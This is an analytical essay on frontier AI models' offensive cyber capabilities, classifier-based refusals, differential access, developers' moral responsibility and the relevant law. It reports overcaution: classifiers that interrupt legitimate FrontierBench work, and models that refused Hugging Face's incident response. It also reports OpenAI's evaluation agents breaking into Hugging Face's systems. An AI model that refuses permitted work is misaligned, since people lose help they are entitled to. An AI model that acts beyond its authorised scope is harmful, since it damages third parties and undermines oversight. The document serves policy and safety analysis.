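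Telling the models why the user wanted help didn't solve the problem. The researchers added short explanations to a set of 50 tasks, such as that the user was a student or was testing a client's systems under contract. Three of the five models hardly changed their responses. Opus 5.5 became less helpful with safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky ones. Neither change is sensible, but it isn't clear how a model should respond to these explanations, because anyone can claim to have a contract.

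Better classifiers could improve these results, but disagreement among the experts suggests a limit. Two experts grading the same proof of concept agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time, and a classifier trained on their judgements would have the same uncertainty.

The researchers ran each model on the benchmark only once and could check answers automatically in just 401 of the 1,290 phases. The tasks also leave out most of the routine defensive work that developers mean to allow, such as patching, so a high refusal rate here doesn't mean that the model would refuse as much of what a security team needs. And since the providers' filters were active, the results apply to ordinary customers, not approved ones.

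### The cost of blocking the wrong people

Fable 5's classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. That average includes sessions spent on ordinary tasks such as writing emails, and the rate can be much higher for technical users.

Anthropic also counted how often classifiers intervened on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls, affecting 26% of its attempts, and 5% of Opus 5's calls, affecting 4% of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers in the same test.

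The 42% reflects more than the cyber classifier, because Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI models, and FrontierBench includes computational biology and work on graphics chips. None of the tasks is an attempt to misuse the model, so the blocks interrupted legitimate work without preventing any misuse. They also distort comparisons between models. Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, but some of that gap probably exists because Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7%, did part of Fable 5's work.

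Biologists have even more reason to complain. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5 it diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, partly because of a test on the outer shells of viruses used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the shell's assembly better than specialised protein models did, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The skill could help someone design a therapy or a dangerous virus, and Anthropic chose to block too much so that it could release the model sooner. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

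A wrong refusal matters most in an emergency. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of its response to the break-in, and it turned to open-weight models that it ran itself.

Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so a refusal of that kind would be a mistake by its own standards. A classifier can easily make this mistake because people investigating a break-in have to paste in the attackers' commands, ask what a hostile program does and work out where the intruders might go next. Much of that text comes from a real attack, and the classifier has to distinguish the victim asking about it from an attacker.

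### The case for giving defenders more

If a developer can't tell from a request alone whether the user is an attacker, it can find out more about the user. Differential access means giving people who defend software earlier or fuller use of a powerful model than everyone else gets. It can range from subsidising a freely available tool for hospitals to letting only a handful of organisations use a model. The more a skill would help an attacker, the stronger the case for strict limits on access.

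The main advantage of restricted access is that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Under a blanket ban, defenders would lose that time while criminals continued to improve their own tools. Customers in an access programme are also easier to hold to account than anonymous chat users, because the developer knows who they are and can cut them off.

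The developer doesn't have to approve every defender individually, because if the makers of a widely used operating system repair it, millions of people outside the access programme benefit. This is the best argument for starting with large software companies, as Project Glasswing did. The argument is weaker for the badge program, which someone wrote years ago for one reception desk and which no large company will ever examine.

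At present, the company selling a model mostly decides who counts as a defender, and critics can reasonably question this. A well-known security firm is easy to verify, but an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains an important open-source library may have little to show except past work. Criminals can forge documents or hack an approved customer's account. Many legitimate customers do both defensive and offensive work. A government agency, for example, may protect its own networks and break into another country's, and people may disagree about whether it is a defender.

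Governments also influence who gets access. Anthropic consults the US government about expanding access to Mythos 5, so a power company in Brazil may depend on decisions it has no say in. Defenders who rely on a hosted model can also suddenly lose access, as Anthropic's customers temporarily did in June 2026 because of a US export control directive.

The same controls can serve the developer's commercial interests. Fable 5 also has classifiers meant to detect attempts to copy its abilities into competing models, and others that restrict its use for developing advanced AI. Anthropic justifies the second group by the danger of speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards. That may well be sincere, but a company would want a rule that handicaps competitors even if it had no effect on safety. Outsiders could more easily trust such decisions if someone outside the company could review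 them and hear appeals.

Monitoring also has a drawback for defenders. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It logs every time an employee looks at the data and promises not to train new models on it. But a company that uses the model to look for security flaws in its own network would leave a list of unrepaired flaws on someone else's computers for a month.

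### Open weights and competitors

Every form of differential access requires the developer to control the model, and publishing the weights ends that control.

In CyberDualEval, the three open-weight models refused a total of 15 of their 3,870 phases. They completed between 59% and 64% of the risky phases that Saebo and colleagues could check, while five of the closed models completed none because they refused. An attacker who wants help with a known flaw can therefore use one of the open models.

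These results seem to conflict with the British and American assessment in July, in which the open-weight Kimi K3 failed every exploit task, but the models and tasks were different. Many of CyberDualEval's risky phases require a proof of concept instead of an exploit, and many of its vulnerabilities are in web applications, where a working attack may be a single command. Restricted access therefore seems to offer little protection against routine attacks on known flaws, but it may keep the hardest kinds of exploit away from most attackers until open models can write them too.

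Closed competitors can also weaken this approach. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, which nearly matched Mythos Preview, through its ordinary chat and programming products. A second model makes little difference if every company with a comparable model has equally good safeguards, but if one company is careless, its model becomes the obvious choice for attackers and the others' restrictions mostly inconvenience their own customers. Models can differ greatly between companies and even within one company's range. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41.4% of CyberDualEval's risky phases, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

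Open weights also help defenders. They let Hugging Face continue its investigation when closed models refused, and a hospital could use an open model to examine its scanner without applying for access. Defenders who can't run an open model themselves gain the least, and they are often the ones who would also struggle to apply for access to a restricted one.

Differential access can give defenders a head start, but not a permanent advantage. Its value depends on how many flaws they find and repair before attackers have similar tools. Finding a flaw early helps little if most of the affected computers still run the old version by the time an open model can exploit it.

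## Is a developer responsible for a capability it did not aim for?

Anthropic wrote that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The company was explaining where the skill came from, and it restricted access to the model all the same. But a developer could turn a statement like this into an excuse:

1. A developer answers for a capability only if it intended the capability or could have left it out at reasonable cost.
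2. The developer did not intend its model's offensive skill.
3. It could not have left that skill out at reasonable cost.
4. So the developer does not answer for the skill.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

A person can be responsible for something without deserving blame for it. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke calls people responsible for a bad effect if they must weigh it in deciding how to act and account for it afterwards. They may have a good justification. A surgeon is responsible in this sense for a scar that an operation required, but does not deserve blame for it.

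### Intended, foreseen, foreseeable and avoidable

An effect can be related to the person who causes it in several ways:

- An effect is intended if the person wants it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Uniacke imagines a driver whose brakes fail and who swerves away from some children towards a pedestrian. If the pedestrian happened to escape, the driver's plan would still have succeeded, so she doesn't intend to hit him.
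- It is foreseen if the person expects it when she acts, whether or not she wants it.
- It is foreseeable if someone in her position would have expected it after reasonable enquiry, even if she didn't.
- It is avoidable if she could have prevented it at reasonable cost.

Suppose a company intentionally trains a model to debug programs so that it can sell a programming assistant. If its previous model learned to write exploits from similar training, the company also foresees that the new one will. Even if the company never tested the previous model, the exploit skill may still be foreseeable.

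"Avoidable" can refer to the capability or to the harm people do with it. A tannery can't make leather without producing foul water, but it doesn't have to empty that water into the river. The argument for excusing the developer is only about whether the capability was avoidable.

### Answering for what a developer can't leave out

The premise that a developer is responsible only for capabilities it intended or could have left out draws on the fair intuition that we shouldn't blame people for what they couldn't help. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), moral blame ordinarily requires that the toolmaker could reasonably foresee the consequences and had enough power to prevent them. If a careful developer could not have foreseen an outcome, blaming the developer afterwards means judging it by knowledge it didn't have at the time.

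The same paper considers a much stricter view from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He proposes that everyone who helps cause a morally significant outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, though other considerations can override this. Taken literally, this could include volunteers who wrote the security articles a model learned from, so the view would have to rely mostly on those other considerations to limit who is responsible.

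John Forge, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, takes a position between these two. He holds scientists responsible for what they intend, what they foresee and what they should have foreseen. He blames someone for not knowing only if it was their job to look, as it is a railway guard's job to check the doors before the train leaves. Forge thinks scientists have a job to look for possible harms because their work can affect so many people, and the same reason applies to developers of advanced models.

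Forge's example is a scientist who reprocesses nuclear fuel for power stations and knows that the same process can produce material for weapons. She can't dismiss the weapons just because she doesn't want them. Forge suggests that she justify the project as if the weapons were its main purpose, and then cite the good use as a reason not to abandon it. He counts only good uses that prevent harm, so a developer could cite the repair of hospital software but not the time its model saves programmers. This seems too strict, since ordinary benefits to millions of people surely have some weight, but Forge's point about foreseen effects doesn't depend on this standard.

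Uniacke's test fits a developer's case more closely. She holds people responsible for someone else's wrongdoing if they can reasonably foresee it and their own actions give that person the means or opportunity. In her view, they then have a duty to try to prevent it, which is stronger than the general duty to prevent wrongdoing by strangers. One of her examples is a bartender who knows that some customer will eventually drive home drunk. The bartender can't take the alcohol out of whisky, but can refuse to serve a customer who is already drunk and holding car keys. Similarly, a developer that can't take the offensive skill out of its model can still decide who uses the model and for what.

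The premise is therefore plausible for the existence of a capability, but false for the resulting harm if the developer could have prevented that harm in some other way.

### What the doctrine of double effect allows

The premise that the developer did not intend offensive skill matters most if intention makes a large moral difference. The best-known defence of that idea is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for an act with a good effect and a bad one:

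- The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing civilians nearby will die, may meet these conditions, but one who bombs those civilians to break the enemy's will does not, even if the same number die.

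Releasing a programming assistant that criminals will sometimes misuse can meet the first three conditions. The developer wants programmers to use the model, and its plan would succeed just as well if no criminal used it. Whether it may release the model then depends on how the benefits compare with the harm. The encyclopedia entry also endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee harm must try to minimise it, even if this means accepting some risk or giving up some benefit. For a developer, that could mean a later launch, more testing or fewer customers.

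A lack of bad intentions is never enough to justify a harm. A doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, however sincerely she wants to relieve the pain. A pilot is still responsible for the civilians he kills, even if he didn't intend their deaths. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a foreseen harm can be permissible, but the person who causes it still has to justify it.

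It can also be hard to say what a developer intended. A developer that trains a model to write proofs of concept for maintainers can't plausibly claim that it didn't intend the model to crash programs, because many proofs of concept work by crashing them. It can still claim that it didn't intend anyone to commit a crime. Philosophers call this general difficulty the problem of closeness, and they haven't agreed on how closely a harm must be tied to someone's chosen means to count as intended.

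The philosopher Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. People's views on whether general-purpose models are worth having may therefore affect whether they see offensive skill as a side effect or believe the company set out to build a hacking tool.

T. M. Scanlon and others argue that intentions show what was right or wrong with a person's reasoning, but don't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. If so, a developer's training aims matter less than what its model can do. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to research on deceptive algorithms, basing safeguards on what the research could enable, whatever its purpose. Focusing on capabilities is also more practical, because outsiders can test a model but can't inspect its developer's motives.

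### The dual-use dilemma and a surprise in mousepox

Biologists have already created a capability they did not aim for. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes how Australian scientists were trying to make an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice. They added one gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally made it far more deadly. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the new strain killed every vaccinated mouse and 60% of genetically resistant mice. The result raised the possibility that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way.

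Miller and Selgelid distinguish between the original users of research, the scientists, and secondary users who turn it to another purpose. The dilemma arises because the original users can often do good only by also giving secondary users a chance to do harm. Uniacke notes that this differs from a typical case of double effect, such as that of a driver whose brakes have failed. The driver has only a moment to choose, and she will hit a pedestrian herself. A scientist usually has time to think, but the harm depends on a stranger's later decision, so its probability is hard to estimate.

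*A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) proposes that something is dual-use only if there is a high enough risk that people will use it to make a weapon, or a great enough threat that they will build it into an improvised one. The mere possibility of misuse isn't enough to create a dilemma, or every timer and mobile phone would present one. Whether something qualifies can change with time and place. On this view, a developer's duties depend partly on what attackers are currently willing and able to do with a model, so the developer can't settle those duties permanently at launch.

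Thomas Douglas, in another chapter of the collection, shows how to weigh the two effects with expected value, the average result after allowing for probabilities. In his example, research on a flu virus has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, the research would lead to this change in the number of lives saved:

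0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = 2,500 − 5,000 = −2,500

The research does more harm than good on average, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. Douglas thinks the method needs substantial changes to answer its critics, but it shows why good intentions and a probable benefit may not be enough.

The result also depends heavily on the estimates, and developers have an interest in choosing favourable ones. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict their products' benefits while their lawyers argue that the harms were unpredictable.

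### When a developer cannot predict its own model

The argument for excusing the developer gets its best support from an older worry about machines that learn. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the maker can't be morally responsible for a learning machine whose behavior they can't predict, even in principle. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for what they do.

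Matthias is right that nobody can predict everything a large neural network will do, but a developer can know that a model is able to find software flaws without knowing which ones it will find. The developer can measure this skill before release, as Anthropic did with its Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests. A developer that knows its product is unpredictable also has a reason to test it widely and limit its use at first.

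In most misuse cases, a human wrongdoer is responsible even if the developer is not. A gap in responsibility is more troubling when no one misuses the model, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack at the time, so it could have foreseen some attack outside the test, even if it could not have foreseen the target.

There is a gap in responsibility when a model has a dangerous skill that competent testers had no reason to look for. The gap shrinks once someone has found the skill. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar point about malfunctions, which may remain unclear to users but become foreseeable to developers once the risk is known to be emerging. The same reasoning applies to misuse. After the results for Mythos Preview became public, a competitor with a much better programming model would have had good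 reason to expect that it could also write exploits.

### How the meaning of "cannot be separated" changes the verdict

A developer might argue that it could not have left offensive skill out because that skill cannot be separated from ordinary competence. "Cannot be separated" has four possible meanings, and each would excuse the developer for something different. It can mean that the tasks overlap, that training on ordinary tasks also improves offensive ones, that the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both, or that separating them is possible but has significant drawbacks.

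| If it means | It may excuse | The developer still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Task overlap | Offering help with steps that repair and attack have in common | Who gets help with the later steps of an attack |
| Training transfer | The appearance of the skill in a model trained for other work | Expecting the skill, testing for it and considering its removal |
| Shared internals | Leaving the skill in a finished model | Who can use the model, and for what |
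| Costly separation | Leaving the skill in if removal would cost far more than it is worth | Finding out what removal would cost |

A developer has a good excuse for a model that helps people find flaws, because legitimate work involves the same tasks, but that excuse is much weaker for a model that helps them complete an attack. The best excuse for leaving offensive skill in a model would be that it depends on the same internal mechanisms as ordinary competence, but hardly anyone has tested whether this is true of exploit skill. A developer that claims the skill can't be removed should therefore be able to show that it tried to remove it.

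A developer has a weaker excuse when separating a capability is possible but has drawbacks, because the drawbacks may be worth accepting. Reserved weights, for example, slightly slow the learning of everything else, which might be justified to keep out dangerous knowledge but not knowledge that any library has. Forge asks a similar question about dual-use goods, which is how hard we must try to regulate something before we can say that we can't. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* asks researchers to consider whether another approach could bring similar benefits with less risk. A developer might, for instance, offer a second model without the skill to customers who don't need it.

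None of the four meanings excuses a developer that doesn't test for offensive skill, releases a capable model without precautions or ignores what its last model could do. The better the evidence that offensive skill comes with general competence, the more confidently a developer should expect it, so a company that calls the skill an inevitable result of better programming can't also claim that it didn't expect it.

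### Six cases

The principles lead to different verdicts on developers in different situations. The first three verdict columns in the table show whether the developer is responsible for misuse of the skill, and the last shows whether the developer may go ahead.

| Case | Excusing argument | Forge's wide view | Uniacke's two conditions | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first surprise, found in testing | No | Only if it should have foreseen the skill | No, while nobody else can use the model | No foreseen harm to weigh during training |
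| Release of a second model after the surprise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the benefits are great enough and it minimises the harm |
| Cyber-specific training for defence | Yes | Yes | Yes, once attackers can foreseeably use the model | Yes, on the same terms |
| Release of open weights | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but minimising harm is harder |
| A third party fine-tunes the model for attack | No | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes, if foreseeable | As for open weights; the third party may not |
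| The developer withholds the model | No | No | No | Yes, if the harm avoided outweighs the loss to defenders |

A developer deserves the most sympathy the first time its model turns out to have a harmful skill it did not aim for. Like the mousepox scientists, it was trying to make something useful. But it is responsible for what it does after it finds out. If an ordinary test would have revealed the skill, a developer that learns of it only because criminals are using it doesn't have the same excuse.

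When a developer builds a second model, it can foresee a capability that it does not aim for at all. Opus 5 is close to this case, because Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks but knew what earlier models could do. Anthropic is still responsible for foreseeable misuse, though it can cite its tests and restrictions in its defence. Whether it acted responsibly depends on details such as its decision to let everyone use the model to search source code for flaws.

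Training for defence exposes a serious weakness in the argument that developers are not responsible for capabilities they did not aim for. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. One trained its model to find and repair vulnerabilities, while the other trained only on general programming and took no interest in security. Under that argument, only the first company is responsible for its model's offensive skill, even if it did more for defenders and took better precautions. This would reward developers for ignoring security. Double effect gives a more sensible result, because helping defenders is a good aim and attacks are not the means to it. When Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 for defence, it avoided advanced exploitation, which is the sort of precaution that the duty to minimise harm requires.

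Open weights differ because the developer has to do most of its prevention before release. OpenAI took foreseeable misuse seriously when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing it. Such tests also create a risk, because the developer has to keep the version it trained to attack secure. Miller and Selgelid point out a similar problem with research on defences against biological weapons, which can produce the knowledge needed to build them. The developer may still be right to publish the weights, since openness also has benefits, as Hugging Face discovered when closed models refused to help it.

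Someone who fine-tunes an open model to carry out attacks is responsible on any of these principles, because that person intends the harm. How much the original developer contributed depends on how much the fine-tuning added. The developer supplied most of the means if a few hours of training restored a skill it had only hidden, but contributed little if the attacker had to teach the model nearly everything. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* draws a similar line for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The paper would let a developer argue that the user's interference broke the link between the developer's conduct and the harm, but only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, since otherwise developers could benefit from having weak safeguards.

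Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers but leaves the developer with other duties. Miller and Selgelid mention that people may steal dangerous biological agents, and thieves could also steal a model's weights. Withholding the model also denies defenders help that might have protected them. Forge regards preventing harm as something to encourage rather than a strict duty, so he wouldn't condemn the developer for denying that help. Someone who judges by expected value has to count every hospital whose flaws stay unrepaired, and may prefer giving defenders limited access to withholding the model entirely.

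### Leaving blame with the person who misuses the tool

Many people would say that this places far too much responsibility on the maker of a general tool. The person who breaks into the badge machine chose to do it, and the developer may have a hundred million customers who didn't. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes a related view among scientists, that they may decide what knowledge to produce or publish without morally judging its likely uses. The "division of moral labour" in his title suggests a defence of this view, in which scientists discover things and governments and police deal with people who misuse them. Developers may be poor judges of who is a criminal, and trying to police every use gives them a worrying amount of power over their customers.

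This is persuasive for everyday skills. Seumas Miller, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, observes that a baseball bat can injure people but doesn't raise a dual-use problem, because hitting someone with a solid object is neither new nor a way to cause large-scale harm. Much of what a programming assistant does is similarly ordinary. If a thief uses one to tidy up a short script, the thief should take the blame.

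Miller's view changes when the possible harm is very great. He argues that people should not foreseeably give others the means to cause such harm, though other considerations can override this rule. Another person's later wrongdoing may reduce the provider's responsibility but doesn't necessarily remove it. Holding a developer partly responsible need not make the criminal any less guilty, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

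A division of labour also works only if someone else can do the other part. The police can't see a model writing an exploit in a private session, and they may learn of the attack only after it has succeeded. The developer of a closed model can monitor that session and stop it. A knife manufacturer has no such control once a knife leaves the shop, which is a good reason to expect more from the developer. This reason is weaker for open weights because the developer also loses control after release, although it could have chosen to keep it.

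### Whether competition makes restraint pointless

A developer may accept all this and still argue that restraint achieves nothing. If it withholds a model or spends a year removing offensive skill, a competitor will release a similar model anyway. Attackers will get what they want, and the more careful company will lose customers and influence. This is often a reasonable description. Miller calls the situation a collective-action problem, in which each company may give too much weight to its own commercial interests because it believes a rival will be less scrupulous.

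Douglas's flu example can show how much difference a rival makes. His calculation assumes that nobody else will do the research. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that another team will do it anyway, with the same results. Restraint then makes a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases:

0.2 × −2,500 = −500

Going ahead still leads to 500 more deaths on average than holding back. The rival reduces the value of both choices, because the other team would probably have produced the vaccine too. Competition therefore can't make a harmful project beneficial when the rival's project would be identical. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the developer's choice doesn't affect how many people die, and its own losses might reasonably decide the matter.

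The competitive argument is stronger if the developer would behave differently from its rival. A company with good safeguards might give defenders several months to repair flaws before a careless competitor releases an equally capable model. That is a reason to build the model and give it to defenders first, but not to release it as carelessly as the competitor would. Delay can also be valuable because it gives defenders time, even if everyone eventually gets the capability.

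The presence of other wrongdoers doesn't remove a developer's responsibility either. In one of Miller's examples, five men each stab a sixth once and he dies, although no single wound was necessary or enough to kill him. Each man is fully responsible for the death, and none is excused because the other four would have killed the victim without him. The comparison is imperfect, since companies that release a dangerous model don't share the killers' intention, but it shows that an action can be wrong even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

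Competition can make it unreasonable to expect one company to restrain itself while its rivals do not. If a developer would accept limits that also applied to its rivals, the natural remedy is a rule that binds them all, and a developer that sincerely makes this argument has good reason to support such a rule.

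## Laws and safety frameworks: rules that look at purpose and rules that look at capability

Several kinds of rule already apply, or could apply, to general-purpose models. Some depend on what a product is for, others on whether its maker could have made it safer, and the newest on what a model can do. A developer's statement that it never trained its model to attack software could decide a case under a purpose rule, but it makes almost no difference under a capability rule.

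### Tools designed primarily for crime

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires states that join it to criminalise certain acts. Article 6, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), covers making, selling or distributing a device, including a computer program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer or disrupting it. It applies only if the person acts without right and intends the tool to be used for such an offence.

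According to the treaty's explanatory report, the word "primarily" was a compromise. It adds an objective test, based on what the tool was mainly designed for, to the test of intent. The drafters expected the objective test alone to "usually exclude dual-use devices". They had considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove that. They also rejected covering every tool, which would have made guilt depend on intent alone. A separate paragraph of the treaty exempts work done for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

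The developer of a programming assistant is therefore unlikely to be liable under Article 6, even if it expects some customers to use the model for crime. It didn't design the model primarily for crime, and the offence requires direct intent, so foreseeing misuse isn't enough.

The word "adapted" could matter more. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on attacks and sells it to criminals has arguably adapted a program primarily for offences, even though the model can still write ordinary code. A security company that does the same fine-tuning for penetration testers can rely on the exemption, even if the two models are identical.

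Users can also commit this offence. An exploit is a computer program, so a person who gets a model to write one in order to break into a hospital may be guilty before attacking anyone.

### The export control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls has 42 participating states, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). The states apply its standards through their own laws, and an EU regulation makes those standards directly binding in every EU member state.

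In 2013 the participants agreed to control some cybersecurity tools, based on a definition of "intrusion software". The US regulations, as quoted in the law-firm article *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, define it as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also take or change data, or make a program follow instructions from outside.

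U.S. export controls cover products "specially designed or modified for the generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software, in the wording quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They also cover the technology, meaning the technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* points out that they do not cover the software itself.

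That last part alarmed security researchers. When the US government proposed to adopt the controls in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal. Many commenters warned that the rule could severely hinder legitimate research. A researcher in Texas who reports a flaw to a software maker in Germany may have to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology.

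The US government renegotiated with the other participants. Since December 2017, the control on technology has excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The American version took effect in March 2022, with corrections in May. It lets companies export the controlled items to most destinations without a licence, unless the exporter knows or has "reason to know" that someone will use the items on a system without its owner's permission. Exporters must also sometimes check whether a researcher works for certain governments. One commenter objected that this would discourage cooperation with independent bug hunters abroad, but the Commerce Department kept the requirement.

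A model that writes exploits does, in a sense, generate intrusion software, but on an ordinary reading nobody "specially designed" a general-purpose model to do that. US regulations also give the phrase a technical definition, under which an item can qualify if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. A developer that trained its model on exploits might find it hard to deny that development had this effect. A developer whose model picked up the skill from ordinary programming would have a better argument, so the claim that the skill is a byproduct could be stronger here than it is as a moral excuse.

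### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

American courts have spent four decades deciding when the maker of a dual-use product is liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Their rulings show how a purpose test works when most customers are honest, though they don't govern hacking.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film companies sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy films for sale or to record a programme and watch it later. The Supreme Court held that selling the recorder was lawful because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court borrowed this idea from patent law's rule on ordinary articles of commerce.

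*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that had both lawful and unlawful uses. Its distributors had promoted it as a way to infringe copyright and marketed it to users of Napster, a similar service, so the US Supreme Court held that they could be liable for encouraging infringement. A product's lawful uses protect the company that sells it unless the company promotes the unlawful ones.

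In March 2026 the Court strengthened this protection. Sony, this time a plaintiff, and other music companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers who shared music illegally. According to the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox had received 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

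The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment. Seven justices held that a provider is liable under this doctrine only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Under their reasoning, copyright owners can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Knowing that customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

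Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the Court's rule. Under it, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who explains that his previous provider cut him off for piracy. Cox could also drop its warning system without risk. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, in which knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may have intentionally aided the shooting. By contrast, in a 2025 case the Court had rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers. The gun makers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not tied them to any particular sale.

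A developer that knows some of its millions of customers must be criminals is in much the same position as the gun makers. If its monitoring shows one account building an exploit against a particular hospital, and the developer keeps serving that account, its knowledge might be specific enough to prove intent under Sotomayor's approach. That knowledge would not prove intent under the majority's rule, but that rule applies only to copyright.

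The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to win copyright cases against AI companies over what their users do. Congress could still change the law, because the Court was interpreting a statute.

### Whether a safer design was available

American product liability law depends less on what the maker intended. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, calls a design defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states ask instead, or also, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

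Evidence about filtering and unlearning could decide such a case. If nobody can take exploit skill out of a programming model without ruining the model, there is no reasonable alternative design. If somebody can, a court can compare the model that the developer sold with the one it might have sold. Courts usually weigh the costs and benefits informally, but a formula from a 1947 negligence case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, gives the idea. A precaution is required if

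*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. For an alternative design, *P* can stand for the amount by which the design lowers the probability.

Suppose that removing exploit skill would cost a developer $30 million in extra training and lost usefulness, and would reduce the chance of a $2 billion attack from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million, so the developer should have removed the skill. Now suppose attackers could restore it with a little fine-tuning, which halves the reduction in risk. The saving falls to $20 million, which is less than the cost. A court would therefore need evidence on how much the method damages other skills, which raises the cost (*B*), and how easily it can be reversed, which lowers the reduction in risk (*P*).

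Some of that evidence could come from the developer's own products. A claimant suing over Mythos 5 might point to Opus 5, which matches it on many general tests but completes fewer exploits. The claimant would still have to show that the difference came from a choice Anthropic could have made differently, which the published results don't show. Removable modules like those in GRAM would be better evidence if they worked in a large model. The alternative must also have been available when the developer released the product, so a method invented in 2028 wouldn't make a 2026 model defective.

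Product liability claims face other obstacles. A developer would argue that the criminal's deliberate act, not the design, caused the harm. The law also mainly covers injuries and property damage, while many losses from computer break-ins are purely financial. A patient injured because a hospital's systems failed would have a better claim than a shop that lost a week's sales.

Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the chatbot's design to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI model is defective because its developer could have left out a dual-use capability.

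### Laws triggered by capability

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined dual-use foundation models by how well they perform tasks that pose serious risks, regardless of the developer's purpose. One such task was carrying out powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

A model qualified if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. A model would therefore still have qualified after unlearning if a few hours of fine-tuning could restore the skill. Safeguards that stopped users from reaching the skill did not exempt a model either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this definition has no legal force, but later laws also apply to models regardless of what their developers intended.

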